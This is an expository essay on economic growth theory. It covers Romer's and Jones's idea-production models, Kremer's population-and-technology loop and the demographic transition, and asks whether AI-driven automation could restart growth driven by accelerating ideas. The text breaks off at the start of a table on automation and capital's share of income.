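# Whether AI Can Restart the Feedback Loop Between Population and Ideas

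## The basic model of ideas and growth

For most of history, more people meant more ideas, ideas raised output, and higher output supported more people. Growth reinforced itself in this way until societies stopped having more children as they grew richer. Economists now disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) can replace population in that loop, or whether growth will continue at roughly the same pace as it did through the spread of electricity and computing.

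Output per person in the United States has grown at a steady rate of around 2 percent a year for the past 150 years, according to *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2022). The theory behind most of the dispute attributes this growth to ideas. In this theory, an idea is a design, method or discovery that lets the same inputs produce more, such as a chemical formula, a factory layout or the code of a program. The theory needs only two equations, one for how workers use ideas to make goods and one for how researchers make new ideas.

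### Why ideas differ from goods

Suppose someone writes the first spreadsheet program, and it saves each bookkeeper who uses it an hour a day. With a thousand users, the program saves a thousand hours a day. With a million users, it saves a million, and nobody has to write it again. But each additional bookkeeper needs another computer.

Economists call the program nonrival because any number of people can use it at once, whereas the computer is rival. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) put this distinction at the centre of growth theory, and Romer shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for the work. A nonrival thing need not be free, since a patent or copy protection can restrict who uses it. Some intangible things are rival. Romer's example is the ability to add, which is tied to a person who can be in only one place at a time. Training a second person to add costs as much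 as training the first, whereas copying a design costs almost nothing compared with creating it.

This matters for growth because a firm can double its output by building a second, identical factory with the same number of workers and machines, without reinventing the product. Doubling the rival inputs is enough to double output, so doubling the engineering as well, to get a better design, more than doubles it. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. Romer gives the example of a firm that makes computer disk drives. It spends 10,000 hours of engineering on a 20-megabyte drive, and one factory with 100 workers makes 100,000 drives a year. With 20,000 hours of engineering, it could have designed a 30-megabyte drive for the same production line. Two factories making the better drive would produce three times the original storage with twice the engineering, buildings and workers.

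The simplest goods equation with this property is one that Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, use when they turn to research:

Y = A·L

In the equation Y = AL, Y is output, A is the stock of ideas and L is the labour that makes goods. A is an index, so when it doubles, the same workers produce twice as much. Dividing both sides by L shows that output per worker equals the whole stock of ideas, not a worker's share of it. In a model that ran on machines alone, output per worker would depend on machines per worker, and a growing workforce would keep spreading the machines more thinly. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, an essay on Romer's contribution, compares ideas with cars. More autoworkers produce more cars, but the number of cars per autoworker stays the same. More researchers produce more ideas, and everyone can use all of them.

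### How researchers produce ideas

The second equation is the idea production function:

dA/dt = θ·R^λ·A^(1−β)

The left side is the amount that researchers add to the stock of ideas per unit of time. R is research effort, in the simplest case the number of researchers, and θ (theta) is a constant for the overall productivity of research. Lambda (λ) accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers working at the same time produce twice as many ideas. If λ is 0.5, they produce only about 41 percent more, because many of them pursue the same discoveries. Beta (β) measures how strongly ideas get harder to find as the stock grows. Many papers write the exponent on A as φ, which equals 1 − β.

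Dividing both sides by A turns the equation into one for the growth rate:

growth rate of A = θ·R^λ / A^β

Researchers can still learn from their predecessors when β is positive. If β is between 0 and 1, a fixed team adds more to the stock each year than it did the year before, because the exponent 1 − β is positive. But these additions shrink as a percentage of the stock, because the stock grows faster than they do. At β = 1 the team adds the same amount every year, and above 1 it adds less each year.

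Now hold research effort fixed and let A start out growing at 1 percent a year. If β is 0, the growth rate depends only on R, which is not changing, so A grows exponentially at 1 percent for ever. For any other β the solution is

A(t) = A₀·(1 + β·g₀·t)^(1/β)

where A₀ is the initial stock, g₀ the initial growth rate and t the number of years. What happens next depends on the sign of β.

| β | Growth rate in year 0 | Year 100 | Year 190 | Stock of ideas in year 190 (start = 1) |
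|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1% | 2% | 20% | 400 |
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 6.7 |
| 3.1 | 1% | 0.24% | 0.15% | 1.9 |

With β below 0, ideas get easier to find. Each discovery speeds up the next, and in this example the bracket in the formula reaches zero in year 200, when A becomes infinite. With β above 0, growth slows but never stops. At β = 3.1, the stock of ideas takes about 244 years to double and roughly another 2,100 years to double again.

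Romer chose β = 0, partly for convenience and partly because he saw no evidence in recent history that opportunities for research were diminishing. He acknowledged that his equation made unbounded growth "more like an assumption than a result of the model".

### Why steady growth needs more and more researchers

In Romer's version, where β = 0, doubling the number of researchers should double the growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicts this, because the resources going into research had climbed for decades while productivity growth had not. He modified the Romer model, in effect by letting β be greater than 0.

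The result follows in a few lines. Start from the growth rate, θ·R^λ / A^β. It can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow at the same rate. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, the top grows at λn. If A grows at rate g, the bottom grows at βg. Setting the two equal gives

g = λn/β

The economy also tends towards this rate. When A grows faster than λn/β, the denominator of the fraction grows faster than the numerator, so A's growth slows. The reverse happens when A grows more slowly than λn/β, and its growth speeds up.

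If n = 1 percent, λ = 1 and β = 3.1 (close to the value of about 3 that Jones gives for the US economy as a whole), the steady growth rate of A is 1/3.1, or 0.32 percent a year. Output per worker grows at the same rate, so living standards double in about 215 years. To keep A growing at 1 percent a year, the number of researchers would have to grow by 3.1 percent a year, doubling every 22 years.

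The formula does not include the general productivity of research (θ) or the share of people who do it. Both affect growth, but only temporarily. If a society with the numbers above permanently doubles its research staff, growth jumps from 0.32 to 0.65 percent and then falls back, leaving the stock of ideas about 25 percent larger than it would otherwise have been. Economists call this a level effect, as opposed to a growth effect. How long the faster growth lasts depends on β. In Jones's calculations, an economy growing at 2 percent whose steady rate is 1 percent closes half the gap in 14 years if β is 3, and in 203 years if β is 0.2.

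These are called semi-endogenous growth models. Growth is endogenous in that it comes from research inside the model, but only partly, because its long-run pace depends on population growth, which the model takes as given.

Sustained exponential growth depends on population rather than better education or a bigger research sector, because the latter two have limits. The share of people doing research cannot exceed 100 percent. Twenty years of schooling make a researcher more productive than no schooling, but if every generation gets the same twenty years, the gain comes only once. People reproduce in proportion to their numbers, which is what exponential growth requires.

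The United States has grown at 2 percent a year, which seems to contradict a long-run rate of 0.3 percent. Jones explains the difference with a rough accounting of growth since 1950. He attributes 0.5 percentage points to rising education, 0.2 to a larger share of the population in work, 0.3 to a better allocation of talent and other resources, 0.7 to a rising share of workers doing research, and the remaining 0.3 to population growth. Everything except population growth is a level effect that must eventually run out, so on this reading the US economy has grown well above its long-run rate for several generations. The figures for research and population growth are uncertain because Jones assumes the strength of the link between researchers and ideas instead of estimating it, and he calls the whole exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

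Because ideas cross borders, n has to be the growth rate of research effort across all the countries that contribute to a common stock of ideas. The formula doesn't apply to a single country such as Luxembourg, which relies mostly on inventions from elsewhere.

When n is zero, the formula gives steady growth of zero. The number of researchers is constant in that case, so A keeps rising but its growth rate falls towards zero, as in the bottom row of the table above. Kremer also makes this point in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. If the number of researchers instead falls by 1 percent a year, and A again starts out growing at 1 percent with β = 3.1, Jones's solution implies that the stock of ideas never rises more than 58 percent above its starting level. He uses the term "empty planet" for this outcome, in which living standards stagnate while the population vanishes.

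The link to population survives in richer versions of the model. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026) add machines, saving, research spending and the obsolescence of old knowledge. They still find that saving and research shares affect only the level of output in the long run. But growth in their model is not always smooth. If existing knowledge makes discovery hard enough, new ideas can fail to replace obsolete ones. The stock of knowledge then falls, discovery becomes easier again, and the economy swings between high and low innovation. Le Van and colleagues describe the parameter values behind their more complex cases as a stress test of the theory, so these swings are a possibility, not a forecast.

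A constant β is an assumption. Jones, in his essay on Romer, sees no obvious reason for β to be constant, and compares research to a diamond mine in which rich veins alternate with poor ones.

### Tasks, automation and substitution

In the equations so far, people do all the work. To include machines, the model must divide production into tasks, or separate pieces of work. Automation means that capital (K) takes over a task from labour. Aghion and colleagues treat AI as the latest stage of a process that began at least 200 years ago and includes the spinning jenny, the steam engine and the computer chip. Automation matters for growth because capital is an accumulable input, meaning that higher output can buy more of it, whereas in modern economies higher output does not lead to a larger population.

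How much abundant machine work can raise an economy's output depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Suppose building houses takes two equally important tasks. Machines make wall panels in a factory, and people assemble the panels on site. Both tasks and output start at a level of 1. Better machines then raise panel-making to 100, while assembly stays at 1.

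With σ = 0.5, output is 2/(1/panels + 1/assembly), or 1.98 after a hundredfold increase in panel-making. A ten-thousandfold increase adds little more, because output cannot exceed 2 while assembly stays at 1. With σ = 1, output is the square root of (panels × assembly), so it reaches 10 with the hundredfold increase and 100 with the ten-thousandfold increase. With σ = 2, output reaches about 30 and 2,550 respectively, and the hundredfold increase would give an output of 25 even without any assembly.

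So when σ is below 1, every task is essential, and one that improves slowly is a weak link that limits total output. In the example with σ = 0.5, panels become so cheap that their share of spending drops from a half to about 1 percent, and nearly all the money goes to assembly. Aghion and colleagues conclude that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

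They also argue that σ is below 1, at least in research. If it were above 1, producing ideas would not require human researchers, and accumulating ordinary capital would be enough to make growth explode even without further automation. That is hard to reconcile with a century and a half of steady 2 percent growth. The future could still be different, because the ceiling in the housing example exists only as long as people do the assembly. Once machines can do both tasks, output can be spent on more of both.

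### What counts as explosive growth

Explosive growth means growth whose rate keeps rising, which excludes exponential growth, whose rate is constant, however fast it is. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

Their example of Type I is an economy in which machines perform every task in making goods, so that Y = A·K. Suppose people save 20 percent of output, and A, the annual output per unit of capital, starts at 0.25 and grows by 1 percent a year for reasons outside the model. If capital does not wear out, it initially grows at 5 percent a year and output at 6 percent. After seventy years A has doubled, so capital grows at 10 percent and output at 11 percent. After another seventy years output grows at 21 percent. Romer's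 case, β = 0, also becomes a Type I explosion once the number of researchers, R, starts growing, because the growth rate rises with R.

Type II is the top row of the earlier table, where β = −0.5 and the model reaches infinity in year 200. It can also arise with β somewhat above 0 if machines do all the research and output is used to buy more of them. No real economy can produce an infinite amount of anything, so the date of infinity is best read as the latest that some limit missing from the model could take hold. Writers who predict a technological "singularity" have meant one type or the other, often without saying which. The two could look much the same over a few decades.

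### The loop

The pieces fit together in a circle:

ideas → output → researchers → ideas

The goods equation describes the first link, from ideas to output. A new idea raises what every worker can produce at the same time because ideas are nonrival.

The second link runs from output to researchers. In the distant past it worked through food and births. In Kremer's model, for example, better technology supports a larger population, which includes more potential inventors. In rich countries, higher output no longer brings more children. The number of researchers can still rise for a time as a larger share of people go into research, but in the long run it grows only as fast as population, at a rate n that is determined outside the loop.

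The idea production function links researchers back to ideas. In it, λ discounts for duplicated research, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

When all three links hold, research effort rises with output, and growth can accelerate even when β is above 0, as long as the extra research outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Growth settles at λn/β if the second link is broken. AI could restore that link if output can buy machines that do researchers' work.

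## How population and ideas reinforced each other, and why the loop ended

The world had about 4 million people in 10,000 BC and 3 billion in 1960. Over that time, annual population growth rose from less than a hundredth of a percent to 2 percent. Kremer showed that a few simple assumptions about land, births and invention are enough to produce this acceleration.

### From technology to people and back

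His model begins with a farming economy in which output depends on technology, people and land:

Y = A·L^α·T^(1−α)

L is the population, which here is also the workforce, T is land, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Since the amount of land never changes, we can set T to 1 and drop it. Dividing by L then gives income per person:

y = A / L^(1−α)

More people on the same land means less income for each of them. The size of the drop depends on 1 − α, land's share of output. Kremer calls one-third a generous estimate. With that value, doubling the population without better technology lowers income per person by 21 percent.

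The second assumption comes from Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that the means of subsistence limit population. Population grows when income per person is above some level ȳ and shrinks when income is below it. This level need not be bare survival, and it can differ between societies with different incentives to have children. In the simplest version of the model, population adjusts instantly, so income never leaves ȳ. Setting y equal to ȳ and solving for L gives

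L = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

With a land share of one-third, the exponent is 3, so a 1 percent improvement in technology supports about 3 percent more people. All of the gain goes into a larger population, and nobody ends up richer.

The third assumption is that each person is equally likely to invent something, however many other people there are. Twice as many people therefore make twice as many inventions, and all of them can use every one. In the terms of the idea production function, research effort R equals the whole population L, λ is 1 and β is 0, which gives

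growth rate of A = θ·L

Population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, so

growth rate of L = θ·L / (1−α)

Everything on the right except L is constant, so the population's growth rate is proportional to its size. A world with twice as many people has twice the growth rate.

This is a Type II explosion, in which population reaches infinity at a finite date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted an equation of this kind to historical population figures. They concluded, presumably in jest, that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

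### The population record

If the model were exactly right, growth divided by population would be the same in every period. The first three columns below come from Kremer's table of world population, and the last column is growth divided by population.

| Start of period | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Growth per billion people (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 1.1 |
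| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.034% | 6.7 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.33 |
| 1400 | 350 | 0.19% | 0.55 |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33% | 0.54 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.64 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.51 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 0.67 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 0.41 |

Between 1700 and 1960, the population grew fivefold and its growth rate rose sixfold, which is close to what the model predicts. After 1960, the growth rate fell even though the population kept rising.

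Kremer tested the relationship with a regression of population growth on population, using 37 periods from one million BC to 1990. If technology improved at a pace unrelated to population, the slope would be zero. Instead, each additional billion people was associated with population growth 0.52 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 0.03. The intercept was indistinguishable from zero, as the model requires. The slope barely changed when he used only the periods after 200 BC (0.54) or gave longer periods more weight (0.50). Population series by three other authors gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82.

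The fit is much worse for the distant past, as the first rows of the table suggest. At a slope of 0.52, the 5 million people of 5000 BC should have taken about 26,000 years to double, but according to the same population estimates, they were doubling about every 2,000 years. These errors hardly affect the regression because in absolute terms they are only a few hundredths of a percentage point. Kremer suggests that people in early history were also settling new land, which the model leaves out. The record therefore supports the claim that larger populations grew faster, but growth was strictly proportional to population only in roughly the six centuries before 1960.

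The same pattern could arise if ideas led to more ideas without any help from a growing population. If β were −3 and the number of people made no difference to invention, the growth rate of technology would rise with the cube of A. Since population also rises with the cube of A, population growth would again be proportional to population. Kremer rejects this explanation because technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise anything like the eightfold this explanation predicts. He concedes that β could have been −3 for most of history and changed recently, but finds this less plausible than a theory in which inventions need inventors.

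The loop can also accelerate when ideas get harder to find. With general values of λ and β, population growth is proportional to L raised to the power

λ − (1−α)·β

and acceleration requires only that this exponent be positive. Kremer's estimates of it range from 0.9 to 1.4. With λ = 1, a land share of one-third and β close to 3, Jones's value for the modern US economy, the exponent would be about zero and population growth would never have sped up. A land share of one-tenth, which Kremer uses as an example in a version with capital, would raise it to 0.7. Either land mattered less than the simple model assumes, or ideas were easier to find in the past than they are now.

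### How good the population figures are

Nobody counted the world's population in 5000 BC, so estimates of early populations combine ancient censuses with guesses about how many people a given kind of farming or foraging could feed. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, a study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, describes how successive authors copied, adjusted and extended one another's figures. For 300,000 BC, for example, the standard figure of one million people is an assumed density of 0.012 people per square kilometre multiplied by an assumed inhabited area of 85 million square kilometres. A later estimate for early humans seems to contain an arithmetical error, since its author wrote 0.5 million people but the stated density and area imply 9.65 million. Published estimates of world population rarely differ by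 more than 30 percent, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy when the authors drew on each other. Roodman adopts error ranges of 25 percent in either direction for 1700, 75 percent for AD 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BC.

This would invalidate the test if the people who compiled the figures had assumed that growth speeds up as population rises. Kremer replies that where his main source, an atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, implies any pattern of growth, it is a different one, in which population jumps after a great invention such as farming and then levels off. If the compilers filled gaps by assuming steady exponential growth, that would also have worked against his result, as would random errors. If the estimate for one date is too low, growth up to the next date looks too fast, which creates a false link between small populations and rapid growth.

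These replies deal with bias better than with simple uncertainty. In Kremer's figures, population grew by 0.037 percent a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and by 0.073 percent a year from then until 1600. The doubling depends on an estimate of 170 million people in AD 1. The demographer John Durand's range for that year has a midpoint of 300 million. If we use that midpoint, with 4 million people in 10,000 BC and Durand's 510 million in 1500, population grew by 0.043 percent a year before AD 1 and 0.035 percent a year from then until 1500, so the acceleration disappears. Under either estimate, growth was much slower before farming and much faster after 1500.

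### Regions that the sea cut off

Kremer's second test compares isolated regions instead of using growth rates. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world, and people in each part had to rely almost entirely on their own inventions until European ships arrived. If population drives invention, the regions with the most land, and so the most people at the start, should have had the most advanced technology by 1500.

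The Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa) had the most land and the most advanced technology. The Americas came second, with farming, cities and the elaborate calendars of the Maya and Aztecs. Mainland Australia came third, and its people lived by hunting and gathering. The Tasmanians, on an island a little smaller than Ireland, lacked the boomerangs, spear-throwers and stone tools with handles that mainland Australians used. Flinders Island has about 680 square kilometres of land, and its people died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

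If population made no difference and every ranking were equally likely, the ranking of the four regions that still had inhabitants would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching the order of their land areas. Including Flinders Island lowers this to 1 in 120.

Kremer also compared the regions' population densities. He assumed that all the regions started with the same density and equally good land, and chose the strength of the link between population and growth so that the model matched the Old World. He then used the model to calculate the densities expected in the other regions.

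| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (matched) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | not calculated |

The model correctly predicts that density in Australia and Tasmania would hardly change in 11,500 years, and that differences in land area would matter far more among the large regions than among the small ones. But its predicted density for the Americas is less than a sixth of the actual density, and matching the Old World requires a link between population and growth about six times as strong as the regression's estimate. Kremer attributes part of the gap to uncertain starting populations and to counting sub-Saharan Africa as part of the Old World, although little technology crossed the Sahara. When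 he treats sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region and starts with 10 million people worldwide, the prediction for the Americas rises to about 0.2.

Five regions are a very small sample. The odds of 1 in 120 are calculated assuming a random ranking, but anything else that increases with land area, such as the variety of climates or of plants worth farming, would produce the same order. Kremer adds two less isolated cases. Britain fell behind the continent after the sea separated them around 5500 BC, and immigrants brought it both farming and metalworking. Japan's early history looks similar, though the evidence is unclear. These cases make a coincidence less likely, but they can't separate the effect of population from the effect of more land and more neighbours.

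The simple model leaves out that a small population can forget ideas as well as fail to find them. Tasmanians, for example, once made bone tools but later lost the skill. Kremer thinks such losses had little importance for the world as a whole.

Comparisons between modern countries are no use for this purpose because a country can use inventions from elsewhere. China and India had enormous populations and low incomes for much of the twentieth century, while Belgium was small and rich, but the ideas available to Belgium depended little on its own population. Poverty may also make people less inventive. Even so, Kremer calculates that adding people to a country would reduce its total inventions only if each person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income.

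### Population or institutions

Many economic historians attribute the rise of modern growth to institutions, such as secure property rights, patents and markets that let inventors profit from their work. If these institutions improved as population grew, they could account for much of the pattern that Kremer explains by population size.

Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, built a model that contains both. As in Kremer's model, land is fixed and people produce ideas. But people choose how to divide their time between working and raising children, and death rates fall as consumption rises. The model represents institutions by a single number, the fraction of output that goes to inventors. This is also the fraction of workers who look for ideas, because people move between jobs until the pay is equal.

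Jones set λ to 0.75 and β to 0.5 and ran the model from 25,000 BC in steps of 25 years. With the inventors' share fixed at half a percent, the economy still nearly stagnated for thousands of years before living standards rose sharply. To match the population record exactly, he then let the share vary from period to period. Where population stagnated or fell, as it did around the time of the Black Death, he set the share to zero and lowered productivity instead.

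In the resulting simulation, the world produces about 110,000 times as many new ideas per year in the twentieth century as it did at the start. The larger population multiplies the number by 108, the larger share of output going to inventors by 245, and the help researchers get from earlier discoveries by 4. Until 1900, population and institutions contribute about equally. The inventors' share then jumps from 0.4 percent in the nineteenth century to 5 percent in the twentieth. If Jones keeps it at its nineteenth-century level, an industrial revolution still happens, but more than 300 years later.

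So in this model some industrial revolution was inevitable, and institutions determined the date. It was inevitable only if ideas raise output per person faster than population growth on fixed land lowers it, which requires λ/β to be greater than the land share. The same condition makes the exponent in Kremer's general formula positive.

Jones inferred the factor of 245 from his model rather than measuring property rights directly. He assumed the figure of 5 percent for the twentieth century and chose the earlier values so that the model reproduced the population figures. Anything else that made people more inventive, such as literacy, printing or the scientific method, would therefore be counted as property rights. The inferred values also depend on β. A β close to zero would imply that inventors received around 5 percent of world output in 5000 BC, and Jones chose a higher β partly because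 this seemed implausible.

The two explanations are also partly compatible. Because ideas are nonrival, a reform that makes each person twice as likely to invent something produces far more ideas in a world of a billion people than in a world of five million. Jones suggests that good institutions may have come and gone in earlier civilisations without lasting effect partly because populations were too small. Neither the regression nor the comparison of regions can establish how much each factor contributed, but the historical evidence supports a loop in which population was one necessary part.

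### Where the acceleration stopped

Kremer's data are about people, but the theory is also about output. Roodman fitted a similar equation to estimates of the whole world's output since 10,000 BC:

growth rate of Y = s·Y^B + δ + random shocks

Here s reflects how much of its output the world reinvests in productive capacity and how well that works, and δ is the rate at which this capacity decays. B measures how strongly growth rises with the size of the economy. If B were zero, growth would be exponential apart from the shocks. The shocks belong in the equation itself because a plague or a lucky invention in one century changes the starting point for the next. Kremer's regression method instead adds noise separately to each period. When Roodman tested both methods on artificial histories with a known B, the estimates from Kremer's method were nearly three times as spread out as those from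 the other.

His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, doubling the size of the world economy raises its growth rate by 46 percent, so each doubling takes only about two-thirds as long as the one before. Infinitely many such doublings fit into a finite time, so output in the fitted model becomes infinite, in a median year of 2047. Changing the ancient figures by the full width of their error ranges moves that date only to 2043 or 2050.

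That stability offers limited reassurance, because the ancient output figures are derived largely from the population figures. Roodman assumed an income of $400 per person in 10,000 BC and, for most dates before 1500, filled the gaps by assuming that income rose in step with population. When he applied the method to income per person alone, it failed badly, with a typical run reaching infinity by 6600 BC.

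The more important problem is with the recent data. Output grew faster than the model predicted in the nineteenth century, but since 1960 it has fallen further and further behind. An explosion in 2047 corresponds to growth of roughly 6.5 percent a year at the 2019 level of output, while actual growth between 2000 and 2019 averaged 3.7 percent. Roodman reads the result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, not as a forecast. When he added a natural resource that production uses up, the model produced a collapse instead of an explosion. But a curve fitted to the past doesn't show whether the mechanism behind it still operates, and for population there is good reason to think it doesn't.

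### Why richer people stopped having more children

The simple version of Kremer's model cannot explain the slowdown after 1960, because it assumes that population responds instantly to better technology. Real populations can grow only so fast. With a land share of one-third, population must grow three times as fast as technology to keep income per person constant. If technology improves by 0.1 percent a year, this requires population growth of 0.3 percent, about the world's rate in 1700. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, it requires 3 percent, but world population growth has never been much above 2 percent. When population cannot grow fast enough to offset the gains from technology, income per person rises.

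Kremer therefore adds a second version in which population growth first rises with income and then falls. In this version, the acceleration itself ends the loop. More people produce faster technical progress, and income rises once technology improves faster than the population can grow. When income passes the level at which families start having fewer children, population growth declines.

Demographers call this change the demographic transition, and it usually has two phases. Death rates fall first while birth rates stay high or even rise a little, so population grows faster. Birth rates then fall too, and growth slows. Jones cites death rates of 4 to 5 percent a year for much of history, about 2 percent worldwide in the early 1950s and 1 percent in the late 1980s. Roodman reports United Nations figures in which the average number of children per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in the early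 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s.

Economists have several explanations for why births fall when incomes rise. Raising children takes time, and when wages are higher, parents give up more income for each hour they spend on it, especially women whose job prospects improve. Parents may also prefer to have fewer children and spend more on the education of each. In Jones's 1999 model, a higher wage makes it easier for very poor people to cover basic needs and leaves them more for children. For richer people, the income lost to raising children matters more, so births rise and then fall as wages increase. The model reproduces the shape of the transition, but its population growth peaks around 2025, some sixty years too late, and its population levels off at more than 25 billion.

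Whatever the exact cause, this change meant that extra output no longer led to more potential inventors. In rich countries, it now brings higher consumption, longer lives and smaller families.

### How growth stayed steady without the loop

In the United States, population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s. Income per person has still grown by an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820, as Roodman notes, with no lasting slowdown, though one might have expected income growth to slow as soon as population growth did.

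Level effects in Jones's accounting of US growth since 1950 provide the explanation. Population growth accounts for only 0.3 of the 2 percentage points of growth. Average schooling rose from 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century, and each extra year raises a worker's output by roughly 5 to 7 percent. The share of the population in work rose from around 55 to 62 percent as more women took paid jobs. Jones bases the allowance for better use of talent on estimates of how much the economy gained as discrimination against women and Black Americans declined.

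Together these three changes account for 1 percentage point of annual growth, and new ideas account for the other point. Jones assumes that a 1 percent increase in the number of researchers eventually raises the useful stock of ideas by a third of a percent. A labour force growing by 1 percent a year therefore accounts for about 0.3 points. The share of workers doing research must have grown by 2 percent a year to explain the remaining 0.7 points. Jones derived the 2 percent figure from the other numbers instead of counting researchers, partly because official statistics miss a lot of research. For instance, they focus on manufacturing and mostly leave out the work of starting new firms.

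Some of these sources may already be close to their limits. The shares of young Americans who finish high school and college, roughly 85 and 33 percent, have changed little since the 1990s. Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, calls such forces "inherently temporary", but they can still last a long time. If 5 percent of workers did research today and that share grew by 2 percent a year, it would take about 150 years to reach 100 percent, though other limits would presumably stop it long before then. Many talented people also never get the chance to do research. Jones points to the populations of China and India and to women who might have become inventors. Bringing these people into research could support growth for decades, but it can happen only once.

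On this account, the steadiness of US growth is something of a coincidence. Several trends with different causes added up to about 2 percent a year for a long time, and the theory doesn't require them to keep doing so. Roodman argues that growth theory easily explains acceleration but produces constant growth only when someone builds a constant growth rate into the model. He therefore thinks the last two centuries could be a pause in a longer acceleration or the start of a slowdown.

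### What happens if the population shrinks

The populations of many countries are on course to shrink. Keeping a population constant requires slightly more than two children per woman. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) cites 2019 United Nations figures of 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy and Spain.

If population falls at a constant rate η (eta) and the number of researchers falls with it, the stock of ideas approaches a ceiling:

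A* = A₀·(1 + β·g₀/(λ·η))^(1/β)

A₀ and g₀ are again the initial stock of ideas and its initial growth rate. The ceiling has an intuitive explanation when λ is 1. If the number of researchers falls by 1 percent a year forever, their total future research equals 100 years of work by today's number of researchers. The stock of ideas therefore levels off at the point that a constant number of researchers would reach in a century and then pass.

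With both g₀ and η at 1 percent a year, Jones finds that income per person levels off 60 to 90 percent above its current level, depending on λ and β. Even in Romer's more optimistic case, where β is 0, income levels off at 2.7 times its current level. The ceiling is higher if population declines more slowly. If β is 3, λ is 1 and population falls by half a percent a year, the formula gives a ceiling 91 percent above current income, with half of that gain arriving within about 85 years.

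In Kremer's farming economy, fewer people would mean more land and higher income per person. European incomes probably did rise after the Black Death. Jones doubts that this could keep a modern economy growing. Machines wear out at 3 to 5 percent a year or more, faster than any likely fall in population, so machines per person would not keep rising. Land does not wear out, but Jones questions whether a lone Robinson Crusoe with the whole earth to herself would be enormously rich. She would not be if the elasticity of substitution between labour and other inputs is below 1, because her labour would limit how much she could produce.

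Birth rates might also recover. Jones mentions that groups with large families, such as ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, make up a growing share of the young, and that fertility could rise again as the status of women improves. Policy might help too, although in his model a government that adopts the best possible policy too late can still fail to escape stagnation. A recovery would raise the population growth rate, n, and therefore the long-run growth rate, λn/β. It would restore the old loop only if births again rose with output.

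## Why earlier technologies did not speed up growth

Higher output no longer leads people to have more children, but it can still pay for more machines, and machines have been taking over human work for at least two centuries. If machines could replace the people who are no longer being added, the loop might have restarted long ago. Since the 1870s, Americans have adopted electric power, combustion engines, semiconductors and the internet, yet income per person has stayed on a trend of about 2 percent growth a year.

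Syverson (2026) points out that earlier general-purpose technologies, meaning technologies with uses throughout the economy, did speed up productivity growth. But these accelerations ended. US output per hour grew by 2.3 percent a year from 1947 to 2007 and has grown by only 1.6 percent a year since, according to *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine* (2025), an article from the technology-policy think tank ITIF. Steam is a special case, because it first spread while growth was picking up from almost nothing. The puzzle is why no later technology permanently raised the US growth rate.

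### A model that predicts acceleration

In 1998 the economist Joseph Zeira published a simple model of automation. Producing anything takes many tasks. People do some of them, and once a task is automated, a unit of capital can replace a unit of labour. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 1. If m is the share of tasks that machines do, weighted by importance, output is

Y = A·K^m·L^(1−m)

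apart from a constant that doesn't affect growth. Capital receives a share m of all income. If A grows at rate g and people invest a constant share of output, output per worker eventually grows at

g / (1−m)

The formula divides g by 1−m because some output is invested in machines. A 1 percent improvement in technology raises output by 1 percent. Investment rises with output, so the capital stock eventually grows by an extra 1 percent, which raises output by another m percent, and so on. If g is 1 percent, growth is 1.5 percent a year when machines do a third of the work, 2 percent when they do half and 10 percent when they do nine-tenths.

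Two centuries of automation should therefore have raised both the growth rate and capital's share of income. Aghion and colleagues note that both were fairly stable in the United States for most of the twentieth century, so the model is incomplete. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggest that people invent new tasks for workers about as fast as machines take over old ones. In that case, m stays constant, and so do the growth rate and the capital share. Aghion and colleagues offer a different explanation, in which m keeps rising.

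### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy. Farming is the standard example. Industries that improve slowly, including many services, take up a growing share of total spending. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. It occurs in the earlier house-building example, where spending moved from cheap factory panels to assembly.

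Aghion and colleagues combined this idea with Zeira's by setting σ below 1, so that every task is essential. Suppose the machines are spread evenly over the automated tasks and the workers over the rest. With σ = 0.5, output is

Y = A / (m²/K + (1−m)²/L)

Capital's share of income is the first term in the bracket divided by the whole bracket. The table shows what happens when A and L are both 1.

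| Capital (K) | Automated share of tasks (m) | Output | Capital's share of income |
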